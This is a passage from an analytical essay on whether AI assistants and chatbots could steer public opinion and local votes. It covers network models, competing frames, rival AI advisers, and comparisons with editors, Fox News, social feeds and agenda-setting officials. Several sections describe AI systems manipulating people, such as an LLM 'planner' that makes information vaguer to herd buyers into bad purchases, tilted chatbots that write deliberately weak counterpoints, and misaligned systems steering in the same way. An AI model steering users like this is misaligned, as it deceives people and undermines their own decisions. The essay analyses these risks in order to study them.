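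### How stubborn are people?

Research on advice gives a rough idea of λ. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined experiments with 17,296 people who estimated a number, saw someone else's estimate and could then revise their own. On average they moved 37% of the way towards an adviser described in neutral terms, and 48% towards one who sounded well qualified. Read as values of λ, these are 0.63 and 0.52. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the results are:

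| Weight on own starting opinion (λ) | Multiplier | Eventual shift from a tilt of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.7 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 1.9 | 0.076 |
| 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.034 |
| 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.022 |

At the values from the advice experiments, the network shrinks the tilt instead of amplifying it. But guessing the distance between two cities is not much like forming a political opinion. People may be more stubborn about abortion, and much less stubborn about an obscure ballot measure because they hardly have an opinion on it to start with.

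There is evidence that real networks can multiply an effect. On the day of the 2012 American presidential election, Facebook showed most of its adult American users a reminder to vote, along with friends who had already voted. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, estimate that this brought roughly 90,000 extra people to the polls directly and another 180,000 through their close friends. However, the message openly asked people to do something nearly everyone approves of, whereas a slight lean in the wording of a post gives friends much less to pass on.

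### What the simulations leave out

In the main simulations, the tilt never changes and the same people keep using the AI. But a company can change the tilt quickly by rewriting the AI's instructions, as the paper's audit of X's chatbot Grok suggests, and people can stop using the AI. In the linear model, if only a fifth of people used the AI, the shift in the example would fall from 0.076 to about 0.018.

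LinkedIn shows how unsettled this use is. Its chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, told Entrepreneur that the tool for polishing posts was less popular than expected because people feared a backlash for posting AI-generated text. In July 2026 the company replaced the tool with a proofreader and added a button for reporting "AI slop", according to *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). More than a million people clicked it within two weeks, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026). Yet the detection company Pangram flagged about 40% of LinkedIn's longer posts as entirely AI-written, so many people evidently use AI anyway.

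Distrust of AI helps only readers who suspect that AI was involved. Röttger and colleagues gave readers 20p each and let them entrust some of it to a paragraph's author. Readers did not know which paragraphs AI had written, and they entrusted about 1.6p more when the author was AI. The AI's paragraphs also persuaded them slightly more.

The model also leaves out anyone pushing against the AI. In the worked example, the AI has 7% of the influence on each person and always pulls towards 0.8. If a campaign that always argued for 0 took another 7% from the neighbours' share, the average would return to exactly 0.4. The campaign would have to reach the same people and last as long as the AI's tilt.

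Another kind of simulation suggests that the number of AI agents and how long they stay also matter. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used language models to play 200 people discussing abortion, and added AI agents that argued for the minority side. The agents had a detectable effect only when there were at least 40 of them; groups of five and 20 had none. When 80 agents left after ten rounds, support for their side ended one point higher than it would have without them, but when they left after 30 rounds, it stayed 5.5 points higher. The model from Tsirtsis and colleagues has no such threshold, and if the AI disappears, opinion returns to where it would have been. However, the agents in the study by He, Shen and colleagues argued openly, and language models may not change their minds as people do.

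### Steering with vague information

A system can also influence a group without tilting the information people receive. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a "planner", such as an AI recommender, that controls only how precise people's information is. The planner can't lie or cherry-pick, and everyone knows how precise the information is.

Suppose people decide one after another whether to try a restaurant. Each gets a private tip and sees what earlier people chose. The public thinks there is a 65% chance that the restaurant is good, and tips are right 70% of the time. Someone told that the restaurant is bad lowers their estimate to 44% and stays away, and everyone who decides later learns from this choice.

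Now suppose the planner wants customers and makes the tips slightly vaguer, so that they are right only 64% of the time. A bad tip lowers the chance that the restaurant is good to 51%, so the person goes anyway. Everyone after them also goes, whatever tip they get. Their choices no longer reveal anything about their tips, and the public belief stays at 65% even if the restaurant is terrible. Economists call this an information cascade.

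The planner's best policy depends on what people already believe. If opinion is strongly against the restaurant, it gives up. If opinion is a little less hostile, it may spend resources on clearer information, hoping that this happens to produce a good tip. Arghal and colleagues simulated car buying with language models as both the planner and the buyers. The planner's choices were close to the mathematical optimum. When the car was bad and the planner wanted sales anyway, buyers' welfare fell by 40% to 50%.

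The political equivalent might be a chatbot that gives only vague answers about a ballot measure leading in the polls, so that voters go along with the majority. This would work only if voters recognised that the answers were vague. If people in the restaurant example thought the tips were still right 70% of the time, they would follow the bad ones. The experiment also has no human participants, and real voters have other sources of information.

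People can make a related mistake by treating opinions that share a source as independent. *An Informational Rationale for Viewpoint Neutrality in Education* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) shows in theory that students who learn from their classmates' choices can give too much weight to what their teachers told all of them. Similarly, ten posts that one model has edited may look like ten independent opinions.

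### Close votes and lopsided ones

A vote records which side people are on, not how strongly they feel. In the worked example, the average opinion rises from 0.40 to 0.476, but the votes that change are mainly those of people who were already close to undecided, as with a change of emphasis.

If a tilt moves two voters in every hundred from no to yes, a measure that would have lost 49 to 51 wins 51 to 49, but one that would have lost 40 to 60 still loses 42 to 58. The tilt changes the outcome only if support would otherwise have been between 48% and 50%.

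Few votes are that close, but one model may influence many votes. If support in 1,000 local votes were spread evenly between 30% and 70%, about 50 would fall in that range, and the tilt would change all 50 outcomes in the same direction. Whoever controlled the model wouldn't need to know in advance which votes would be close.

Opinion itself may also shift more when a group is closely divided. In simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues, opinion moved furthest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

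### A field test

Nobody has yet measured this kind of accumulation on a real platform, though Tsirtsis and colleagues say such a measurement is needed. A platform could test for it by reducing an existing tilt for some users, without adding a new one. Röttger and colleagues generated several drafts and chose the one whose stance best matched the writer's, which cut the exaggeration of writers' opinions by 55%. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not work. Researchers could adapt the draft-selection method to a directional tilt.

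Researchers would randomly assign whole communities, whose members mostly read each other's posts, to the ordinary editor or the corrected one. They would measure the one-off tilt by comparing posts before and after editing. Private surveys over several months would then show whether the two groups' opinions drifted apart by more than that amount. The surveys would need to include people who never used the editor, since any effect on them must have come through other people. Then every community would get the corrected editor, and further surveys would show whether the gap closed.

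The trial would have to be very large. Jones and colleagues matched about 15 million Facebook users to voting records, and could still only estimate that the direct effect on turnout was between 0.03 and 0.44 percentage points. It would be easier for researchers to study LinkedIn's withdrawal of its editing tool, comparing communities that had used the tool heavily with those that had not. But LinkedIn introduced the "AI slop" button at the same time, so it would be hard to tell which change had caused any difference.

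## Do counter-frames and rival AI systems cancel the steering?

In the network model, an opposing campaign as strong and as long as the AI's brought average opinion back to where it started. Experiments with people have had much the same result when two good arguments opposed each other. But the experimenters made sure that the same people heard both arguments, which nobody does for a chatbot's users. Competition between AI companies might supply the opposing argument without anyone arranging it, and a theorem describes when that would work.

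### When people hear both sides

Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, studied what happens when frames compete. Their main issue was a proposal to limit urban growth. They first asked a separate group of people to rate possible arguments, and used the ratings to sort the arguments into strong and weak ones:

| | For limiting growth | Against limiting growth |
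|---|---|---|
| Strong | It protects open space | It raises the cost of housing |
| Weak | It builds stronger communities | The question is too complicated for voters |

Participants then read different combinations of these arguments, sometimes with one repeated, and a comparison group read none. A strong argument on its own moved opinion. Two strong arguments on opposite sides left opinion roughly where it would have been without either. When participants read a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other, opinion moved towards the strong side, and in some cases the weak argument pushed people further in that direction. Repeating a weak argument didn't make it more effective.

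So a counter-frame has to be good to work. An AI summary that makes the full safety case for a road and then adds a weak point about cost looks balanced because it includes both sides. But if Chong and Druckman's result carries over to AI summaries, this one could favour the road more than a summary that left cost out.

Timing also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the same researchers showed people competing messages about urban growth and about the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. Messages that arrived together cancelled out, as before, but when they arrived days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

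Suppose a summary lowers support for a road by ten points, a reply raises it by ten, and each effect shrinks to three points after a few weeks. If people read both on the same day, support doesn't change. If they read the reply a few weeks after the summary, just before the vote, support ends seven points above where it started, and in the reverse order it ends seven points below. A chatbot may often be the last source people consult, since they can use it while filling in the ballot, after they have thrown the leaflets away.

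Chong and Druckman found an important exception among participants they had encouraged to judge each message as they read it. These people formed lasting opinions and gave more weight to what they had read earlier. For such voters, the danger is the first summary they read, and a reply in the final week may come too late.

Conversation can supply a counter-frame too. Druckman's 2004 paper on the subject, *Political Preference Formation*, used problems like Tversky and Kahneman's puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the original study, 72% of participants preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the certain option was described as 400 deaths, the same outcome, only 22% chose it.

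Druckman gave some participants one version of each problem and others both opposing versions. Another set discussed the problem in groups of four, where either everyone had read the same version or two people had read each. Seeing both versions, or talking to someone who had read the other one, greatly reduced and often eliminated the framing effects. Talking only to people who had read the same version reduced them less.

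The disease problem is an easy case for competing frames to cancel out, because 200 saved and 400 dead describe the same outcome, and a person who sees both descriptions can see that the wording makes no difference. But a road's price and its accident record are different facts, and somebody who has heard both still has to decide how much each one counts. An earlier experiment by Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) is closer to the road case. Participants read an article that framed campaign finance reform as a matter of either free speech or special interests. The article's effect survived discussion among people who had read the same version, but not discussion in groups that included readers of both.

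A committee's protection, then, comes from its members arriving with different frames. If five members each consult one of two equally popular assistants with opposite tilts, the chance that all five consult the same one is 1 in 16. If one assistant has 80% of users, the chance rises to about a third. If both assistants tilt the same way, the members of every committee will share a frame, however much they talk.

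### Who gets to hear the reply

In all these experiments, the two frames reach the same audience. This is roughly true of election leaflets, because the other party can read a leaflet and deliver its reply to the same homes. Chatbot conversations are private, so the residents who want the road rebuilt don't know which of the chatbot's answers they need to reply to.

They can and should still campaign on accidents in general. Their message then competes with the chatbot's only among people who see both. If a reply reaches 40% of the chatbot's users and fully cancels the tilt for them, 60% of the original effect remains. The reply is also more likely to reach people who follow local politics closely, while the chatbot's answer probably matters most to people who don't.

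A missing option is harder to counter than a missing argument. Chong and Druckman's participants knew what the proposal was, and the opposing frames gave them reasons to support or reject it. If an AI summary of a consultation leaves out the third route, there is no debate about that route in which someone could offer a counter-frame. The people who suggested it may notice the omission if the summary is published before the decision, but other readers have nothing to prompt them to ask about it.

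AI makes counter-frames much easier to produce. Anyone can ask a chatbot for the best case for the other side, and the instruction has some effect. When Tsirtsis and colleagues put an ideological viewpoint into the models' instructions, the tilt in the models' editing moved in the expected direction. The tilt in favour of abortion weakened as the viewpoint became more conservative, and eventually reversed. But the user has to think to ask, and if someone has deliberately tilted the system, it could write a weak reply to its own framing.

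### Advisers with opposite biases

A second opinion from a rival company avoids this last problem. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a person can do well by consulting several AI systems, even if none of them shares that person's values, provided the person's values lie roughly within a mixture of the systems' values.

Take a voter who gives cost and safety equal weight, 0.5 each, and must choose between a cheap repair of the road and a full rebuild. Each option has a score from 0 to 1 on both considerations. There are three possible advisers, who weight the same scores differently:

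| | Cost score | Safety score | Voter (0.5, 0.5) | Adviser at (0.8, 0.2) | Adviser at (0.7, 0.3) | Adviser at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Rebuild | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The rebuild is better for the voter, but the voter hasn't seen the accident record and, without it, would pick the repair. The advisers have seen the record, and each wants the voter to choose the option that suits that adviser.

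If the two advisers are at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3), both prefer the repair. Neither has a reason to mention the accident record, so the voter picks the wrong option despite consulting both. If the advisers are at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the one who cares about safety reveals the record because doing so gains it 0.40.

The same result holds for other numbers, as long as the voter's weights are the average of the two advisers' weights. The voter's gain from any switch is then the average of theirs. Here, when the choice switches from the repair to the rebuild, one adviser loses 0.20 and the other gains 0.40, so the voter gains 0.10. Whenever the truth would help the voter, it must therefore help at least one adviser, who then has a motive to tell it. The voter doesn't need to know the weights or which way each adviser is biased.

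Real values won't match so neatly, so the theorem allows for a mismatch, ε. This is the largest gap, across all options and possible states of the world, between the voter's scores and those from the closest mixture of the advisers, ignoring any constant difference. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the voter does at most 2ε worse than with a single adviser who fully shared the voter's values.

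For the advisers at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), ε is zero. For the pair at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3), the closest mixture is the second adviser alone. An option that is perfect on cost and useless on safety scores 0.7 with that adviser and 0.5 with the voter, so ε is 0.2 and the voter could lose up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof also works for mixtures whose weights add up to less than one, which lowers this limit to about 0.29. The actual loss in the road example is 0.10.

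The result has two main versions. In one, the voter talks to all the advisers before each decision. In the other, the voter tries them all, picks the best and then uses only that one. The same 2ε limit holds in the second version, because an adviser who wants any influence must first offer the voter more than its rivals do. The second version matters in practice because many people and most ministries will settle on one system.

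### What the theorem leaves out

The voter in the theorem knows how each adviser behaves, asks each one the best possible questions and draws the right conclusions from the answers. Real users can't do this with a chatbot, and the evidence on slanted summaries and writing assistants suggests that they often don't even notice the slant. A ministry could run a proper trial of several systems, but it would catch only the omissions that somebody knew to look for.

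Collina and colleagues also prove a version for a voter who makes mistakes and simply reports, each round, how good each option looks so far. This version needs an extra assumption about how the voter's knowledge overlaps with the advisers'. With two options, the paper's formulas guarantee estimates within 0.1, nine times out of ten, only after about 60 trillion rounds of conversation. Worst-case formulas are usually far too pessimistic, and a real conversation might reach that accuracy in five minutes, but the formulas don't guarantee that.

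In the theorem, the voter also starts with a complete list of options. The result therefore applies to framing and the selection of facts, but does little against agenda control, where the voter has never heard of the third route. The logic could probably extend to agenda control, since a rival adviser who wanted the third route would have every reason to mention it, but this would require an adviser whose interests happened to favour that route.

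The guarantee also depends on advisers committing to their behaviour in advance and acting separately. Collina and colleagues think the commitment assumption suits current models, whose weights stay fixed after training, but expect it to fit less well as AI agents carry more memory between sessions. A system that learns how a particular voter reacts can change its approach halfway through. The guarantee would also not cover companies that agreed to keep quiet about the accident record, because it is based only on what each adviser gains by acting alone.

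Finally, the theorem's guarantee covers only a single user, or many users with identical values. Two advisers who give cost weights of 0.8 and 0.2 fall on either side of a voter who gives it 0.5, but not of one who gives it 0.05 and would accept almost any price for a safer road. People with unusual values benefit least from competition, which is also a common complaint about markets and voting.

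### Tests of the mixture condition

Collina and colleagues tested the central condition on data. In one test, a language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios while playing an ordinary person with common sense, and its scores stood in for the user's values. They then created 100 imperfect copies by rewording the instructions. The best mixture of the copies had about half the squared error of the best single copy. In a similar test with films, where the target was average human ratings, the best mixture cut the error by more than 70%.

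They also compared individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys with those of nine language models. A weighted combination of the models consistently matched a person better than any one model did.

The film and survey results are more useful because they involve real people's opinions. But a hundred rewordings of one set of instructions, all given to one model, are not much like a hundred companies. In all these tests, the researchers also fitted the weights to known answers. A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single copy. Someone who asks several chatbots and splits the difference is taking a simple average, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to them. It helps them when one of the systems has a reason to tell them what the others left out.

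The paper's simulations of the competition are small, with at most six advisers and nine options. The simulated user always did at least as well as the theorem predicted. In most cases, much of the benefit came from adding a second adviser. If that holds more widely, a market with a few AI companies could still protect people, as long as the companies differ in the right way.

### Do rival systems lean in different directions?

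The condition is easy to satisfy if systems are biased at random. Suppose every developer aims for a weight of 0.5 on cost and misses, with errors equally likely to be too high or too low. With five independent systems, the chance that there is at least one on each side of the voter is 15 in 16, or about 94%.

A shared bias weakens this protection. Suppose the systems' weights are instead normally distributed around 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that five of them bracket the voter drops to about 11%, and it would take around 30 systems to raise it to 50%. Bracketing also becomes harder as the number of considerations grows. Even with unbiased, random misses, five systems surround the voter's values only 69% of the time with three considerations and 31% with four. Near misses still give partial protection, since ε would be small. But if no system gives any weight to traffic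 noise, for example, competition gives none of them a reason to mention it.

The evidence so far leans towards shared bias. In the editing experiment, models from different companies mostly tilted posts the same way, and Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models were trained on largely the same internet text. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that models also give similar answers more generally. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the answers fell into two main clusters, the larger describing time as a river and the smaller as a weaver.

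A metaphor about time won't affect anyone's vote, but suggesting ways to make a road safer is a similarly open-ended task. If every model suggests the same four ideas, a person who consults three models may become more confident that there are no others.

Models do lean differently on some tasks. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, asked three assistants for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week in May 2025. Compared with Google News, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini favoured right-leaning outlets and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned modestly to the left. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave slightly more exposure to right-leaning outlets and favoured the websites of institutions and civil-society groups. A reader who used both GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini would have seen outlets from a wider political range than a reader who used only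 one. However, these models are now several generations old, and an outlet's politics are only a rough guide to what a particular article says.

For deliberate tilts, it is more useful to look at what the companies want. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each funded by a different drug company. Each system favors its sponsor's drug. Because one company's gain is another's loss, these biases cancel out in the average, leaving the doctor's interest in the best treatment.

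By the same logic, asking several assistants should protect a ministry that is choosing which company's AI to buy. It gives much less protection when the ministry asks how heavily to tax AI companies, because the developers all have the same interest on that question and competition does little to counter an interest they share. A foreign developer, someone who retrains an open-weight model or a public body that runs its own system might have different interests on tax, and an adviser from one of them could make a large difference if it had enough users.

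With misaligned systems, too, the effect of rivalry would depend on whether their aims differ. Rivals would expose one another's steering if training went wrong differently in each system, but adding rivals would do little if it went wrong the same way in all of them.

### People who use only one system

Opposite tilts can also cancel across an electorate when each voter uses a single assistant. Suppose two assistants with opposite tilts each move two in every hundred of their own users. If they have equal numbers of users, the total vote stays the same, although some individuals have changed sides. If one has 70% of voters and the other 30%, the net shift is 0.8 voters in every hundred towards the larger one's side. That is less than half the shift a monopoly could produce, but enough to settle a very close vote.

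The relevant market share is the share among the people taking part in a given decision, and for a committee of seven that could easily be 100%. General market share is only a rough guide to it, because a company might dominate business use but have few voters as users, or serve many voters but few of the officials who write consultation summaries. A ministry that buys one assistant for all its staff removes competition between assistants within the ministry, even if the wider market is competitive.

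### Giving users the slant they like

The advisers in the theorem want to influence a decision. AI companies also want customers, and customers may prefer an adviser who agrees with them. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2010) tested this old worry about newspapers in *What Drives Media Slant?*. They identified phrases that Republican and Democratic members of Congress used at different rates, such as "death tax" and "estate tax" for the same tax, and measured how often 433 American daily newspapers used them.

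Readers preferred newspapers whose slant matched their own politics, and newspapers adjusted their slant in response. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant between newspapers, while the owner's identity accounted for far less.

This evidence may offer some reassurance about developer-directed AI, but only on questions where users notice a slant and have a view that it offends. Newspaper owners often have strong political views, yet the evidence suggests they mostly printed what sold. An AI company that pushed its own line against its users' wishes would similarly risk losing them to a rival. But most people have strong feelings about the estate tax and none about the third route for a road. On questions like the road, demand puts hardly any pressure on the supplier in either direction.

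Demand also affects whether people hear rival frames. If conservatives choose a conservative assistant and liberals a liberal one, hardly anyone will hear both frames, even though the market offers both. The net effect on a vote may be close to zero even as each side becomes more certain of its views. A single company with no rivals could divide people in the same way if its assistant tailored its answers to each user.

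In an earlier theoretical paper, *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that this can happen even when readers are neither lazy nor partisan. Someone who is unsure which outlets are accurate will reasonably think better of one whose reports fit what they already believe, so outlets that want a reputation for accuracy slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs. The bias shrinks when readers soon learn the truth from another source. People can check a weather forecast the next day, but they may have to wait ten years to check a chatbot's prediction of how many accidents a new road will prevent, and they can never check it if the road is voted down.

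This also weakens the version of the theorem in which the user tries several advisers and keeps the best. That version works if users keep the adviser that leads to the best decisions. If they judge by how agreeable or sensible the answers seem, companies will compete on that instead.

### When competition helps, and how to find out

Competition should help most when the question is well known, suppliers have opposed interests, and users hear from more than one supplier before deciding. A national election with two organised parties comes fairly close to this. Competition should help least when a committee relies on one assistant, the developers share an interest in the outcome, and the summary omits an option nobody else will mention. Many local votes fall in between, because people have other sources of information but seldom look for them.

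Three kinds of data would narrow this down. The easiest to collect is a record of what each leading system leaves out. Testers could give the systems the same consultation documents, on a range of real decisions, and note which options and facts each one omits. Using two systems protects a reader if they omit different things, but even using all of them won't help if they all omit the third route. Testers should include some questions on which the developers compete and some on which they have a common stake, such as AI regulation, and compare how much the systems' omissions differ in each group.

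How people use rival assistants matters as much. Surveys that ask people which assistants they use will overstate the protection, because someone may write emails with one and ask another about politics. A better measure is how many people ask two systems the same political question before they vote. Researchers could measure this with volunteers' browser records or with short diaries kept during a local referendum campaign.

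An experiment could then test whether a second assistant offsets the first one's tilt. Researchers would randomly assign people to one tilted assistant, two that lean the same way or two that lean in opposite directions. Some people with two assistants would use both on the same evening, and others would wait three weeks between them. If Chong and Druckman's results apply here, opposite tilts should cancel on the same evening, and the later assistant should have more influence after three weeks. Another group would have two assistants but could ignore one, as people can at home. If most of this group never opened the second assistant, its tilt would hardly matter.

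## How AI compares with editors, search engines and committee chairs

Voters and ministers relied on others to select their information long before chatbots existed. Newspaper editors picked stories, search engines ranked pages, and officials summarized consultation responses. These are all gatekeepers, meaning people, institutions or systems that determine what reaches an audience or a decision-making body. How much AI adds to the danger of decisions being steered depends partly on how its power compares with theirs.

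AI systems, editors, search engines and committee chairs can be compared as gatekeepers on six measures. Reach is the number of people who get information through a gatekeeper, and concentration is how much of the total audience the few largest gatekeepers hold. Place in the procedure is whether a gatekeeper advises or decides what goes to a vote. Visibility is how easily outsiders can see what the gatekeeper chose, and accountability is whether anyone can punish or remove it. The sixth measure is how easily people can bypass the gatekeeper.

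### How many people ask a chatbot

The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that, on average across 48 markets surveyed, 54% of people get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television, and 51% from news websites and apps. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) finds that a much smaller share, 10%, use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. Press Gazette (2026) reports that chatbot use for news isn't rising in Britain or the United States.

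The pattern is similar for elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in October, 8% of American adults, or roughly 20 million people, were using chatbots to get information about the election. In Britain, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) estimates that up to 13% of eligible voters had consulted a chatbot about politics before the 2024 general election. In the same survey, 9% of people listed chatbots among their sources of political information, and 54% listed television.

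Six in ten American adults say they read AI summaries on search pages, compared with 13% who get news from chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Most of those summaries are presumably about recipes, symptoms and opening hours, but a person who looks up a ballot measure may now read an AI account of it without having chosen to ask an AI.

| Gatekeeper | Reach | Concentration | Place in the procedure | Visibility | Accountability | Going round it |
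|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News editors | 51% use news sites or apps | Low nationally, often high in one town | Advise | High: everyone can read the same page | Owners, libel law, lost readers | Easy: read another paper |
| Broadcasters | 52% watch television news | A few large channels | Advise | High: everyone can watch the same programme | Regulators in some countries, lost viewers | Easy: change channel |
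| Search engines | Billions of users | Very high | Advise, by ranking sources | Medium: anyone can repeat a search | Regulators, to a limited extent | Fairly easy: scroll down or switch |
| Social feeds | 54% use social or video networks for news | High | Advise, by ranking posts | Low: every feed is different | Regulators, to a limited extent | Harder: users can't see what the feed left out |
| Chairs and officials | One body at a time | Total within that body | Often decide what is voted on | Mixed: agendas are often public, reasons often aren't | Elections, dismissal, courts | Hard: needs a rule or a majority |
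| AI assistants | 10% use chatbots for news | High: ChatGPT reaches 44% of US adults and Gemini about a quarter | Mostly advise, but also draft for those who decide | Low: conversations are private | Lost customers, some regulation | Easy at home, hard in an office with one system |

An assistant differs most from an editor in visibility. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots recommended candidates before the 2026 midterms. Unlike a newspaper's endorsement, each recommendation goes only to the person who asked.

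The figures for reach also need care, because they count people but don't measure how much those people depend on the source. The heaviest news consumers are the most likely to use chatbots for news, at 18%, compared with 7% of those who get news only once a day. So for now, the people most exposed to the news chatbots show also tend to see what editors chose.

### What three extra articles can do

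Researchers can rarely measure an editor's power, because editors write about what people already care about. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) avoided this problem by persuading American news outlets to publish at randomly chosen times. After nearly five years of negotiations, 48 outlets helped, most of them small, and 33 took part in the main experiment.

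In each of 35 rounds, the researchers chose a broad policy area, such as immigration or water, and two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within it. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and randomly chose one of them for publication. Each round produced about three extra articles.

Those few articles led Americans to write about 13,000 additional Twitter posts on the policy area over the following week, equal to 63% of a normal day's posts or about 10% of a normal week's. The effect had disappeared by the sixth day. Republicans and Democrats responded by similar amounts, and the balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. Some of that movement may have come from people who already agreed and were prompted to post.

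Larger outlets can probably increase public discussion of a subject much more. King and colleagues looked informally at a New York Times story about fracking and drinking water, which appeared when little else on the subject was in the news. Posts about water quality rose by more than 300% in a day, compared with 19% on the first day of the average experiment.

The outlets had to agree to cover the same subject in the same week, whereas a widely used AI model can give the same emphasis in a million conversations without any such agreement. But an article can raise a subject that its readers weren't thinking about, while a chatbot usually responds to a question. Among people who use chatbots for news, the most common use is asking follow-up questions (42%), ahead of getting the latest news (35%). Much of the time, an editor has already chosen the topic, and the chatbot influences only how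 the user understands it.

### Fox News and the vote

The spread of Fox News is a better benchmark for effects on votes than posts, which don't decide elections. Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies in about a fifth of American towns added the channel. Which towns got it seems to have been largely a matter of chance, after accounting for known differences between them. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, compared voting in 9,256 towns and found that Republicans gained between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points in the presidential vote where Fox had arrived. A margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 presidential election, so even an effect this small could have mattered.

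*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used a different natural experiment. Fox News has different channel numbers in different places, and its number affects how much people watch it but doesn't correlate with the local characteristics that predict voting. Among viewers who watched more because of the channel's position, an extra two and a half minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points.

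Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose slanted news and their views shift as they watch it. Its estimates of Fox's total effect are much larger. According to the Benton Institute's *A New study shows that Fox News is more powerful*, Fox added 3.59 points to the Republicans' share of the two-party vote in 2004 and 6.34 points in 2008 under this model. Yurukoglu warned of considerable uncertainty and said the result was higher than he would have guessed. The low and high estimates are for different elections, and Fox had a bigger audience by 2008, but the range still shows how hard it is to measure a single gatekeeper's power after years of study.

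Fox's viewers also know roughly what slant they are getting, and most of them want it. In the British survey, 62% of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them politically neutral. An assistant with a slant could therefore reach people who would never choose a partisan channel. Its effect might fade if they stopped using it, since people who went back to Fox after a month of CNN soon lost most of what they had picked up.

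### What feeds leave behind

Social media feeds resemble AI assistants more closely than newspapers do, since software chooses a different selection for each user. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 American election in which researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

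An experiment on X suggests that this result is less reassuring than it looks. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

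Switching the algorithm off had little effect. According to Nature Asia (2026), the algorithm had shown users more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, and users had started to follow conservative activists. Users still see posts from accounts they follow in a chronological feed. The Facebook and Instagram experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it couldn't show how the algorithm had affected people when they first started using it.

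Chatbots may have less lasting influence than social media feeds, because their users don't build up a list of accounts to follow. But an assistant that introduces someone to a website or a campaign group could change what that person reads afterwards, and correcting the assistant wouldn't undo this. For the same reason, a trial that removes a slant from an assistant people have used for a year might find no effect, even if the slant had changed what they read.

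Outsiders can sometimes alter a feed without the platform's help. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and software moved them up or down. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about two points out of 100. A similar tool could in principle add missing facts to a chatbot's answers, but somebody would have to find those facts, whereas a feed already contains the posts that the tool moves.

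### An official who makes one offer

Editors, channels and feeds can only influence how people vote, but some officials can decide what people vote on. Romer and Rosenthal's model of the budget referendum shows how much power this gives them.

An official proposes a school budget that five residents must approve. Their preferred budgets are 80, 90, 100, 115 and 130, and each resident dislikes overshooting and undershooting equally. If the town rejects the proposal, spending falls to 60. A resident who prefers *p* will accept any proposal up to 2*p* − 60, because anything higher is further from *p* than 60 is. The five residents' limits are therefore 100, 120, 140, 170 and 200.

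An official who wants the largest possible budget needs three votes and can get them with a proposal of 140. If residents could propose amendments, the middle resident's preferred budget of 100 would beat every other, so being the only one who can make proposals gains the official an extra 40.

Now suppose an AI adviser emphasises the benefits of schools and raises everybody's preferred budget by 5.

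| Who can propose a budget | Result without the adviser | Result with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Any resident | 100 | 105 |
| Only the official | 140 | 150 |

The adviser gains 5 points when residents can amend the budget. To match the official's 40, it would have to move everybody's preferred budget by 40 points, far more than any shift in the experiments on slanted summaries. The adviser's effect doubles when only the official can propose a budget, because each point added to the middle resident's preferred budget raises the highest budget that resident will accept by two points. An official with this power would therefore gain more than anyone else from a slanted chatbot.

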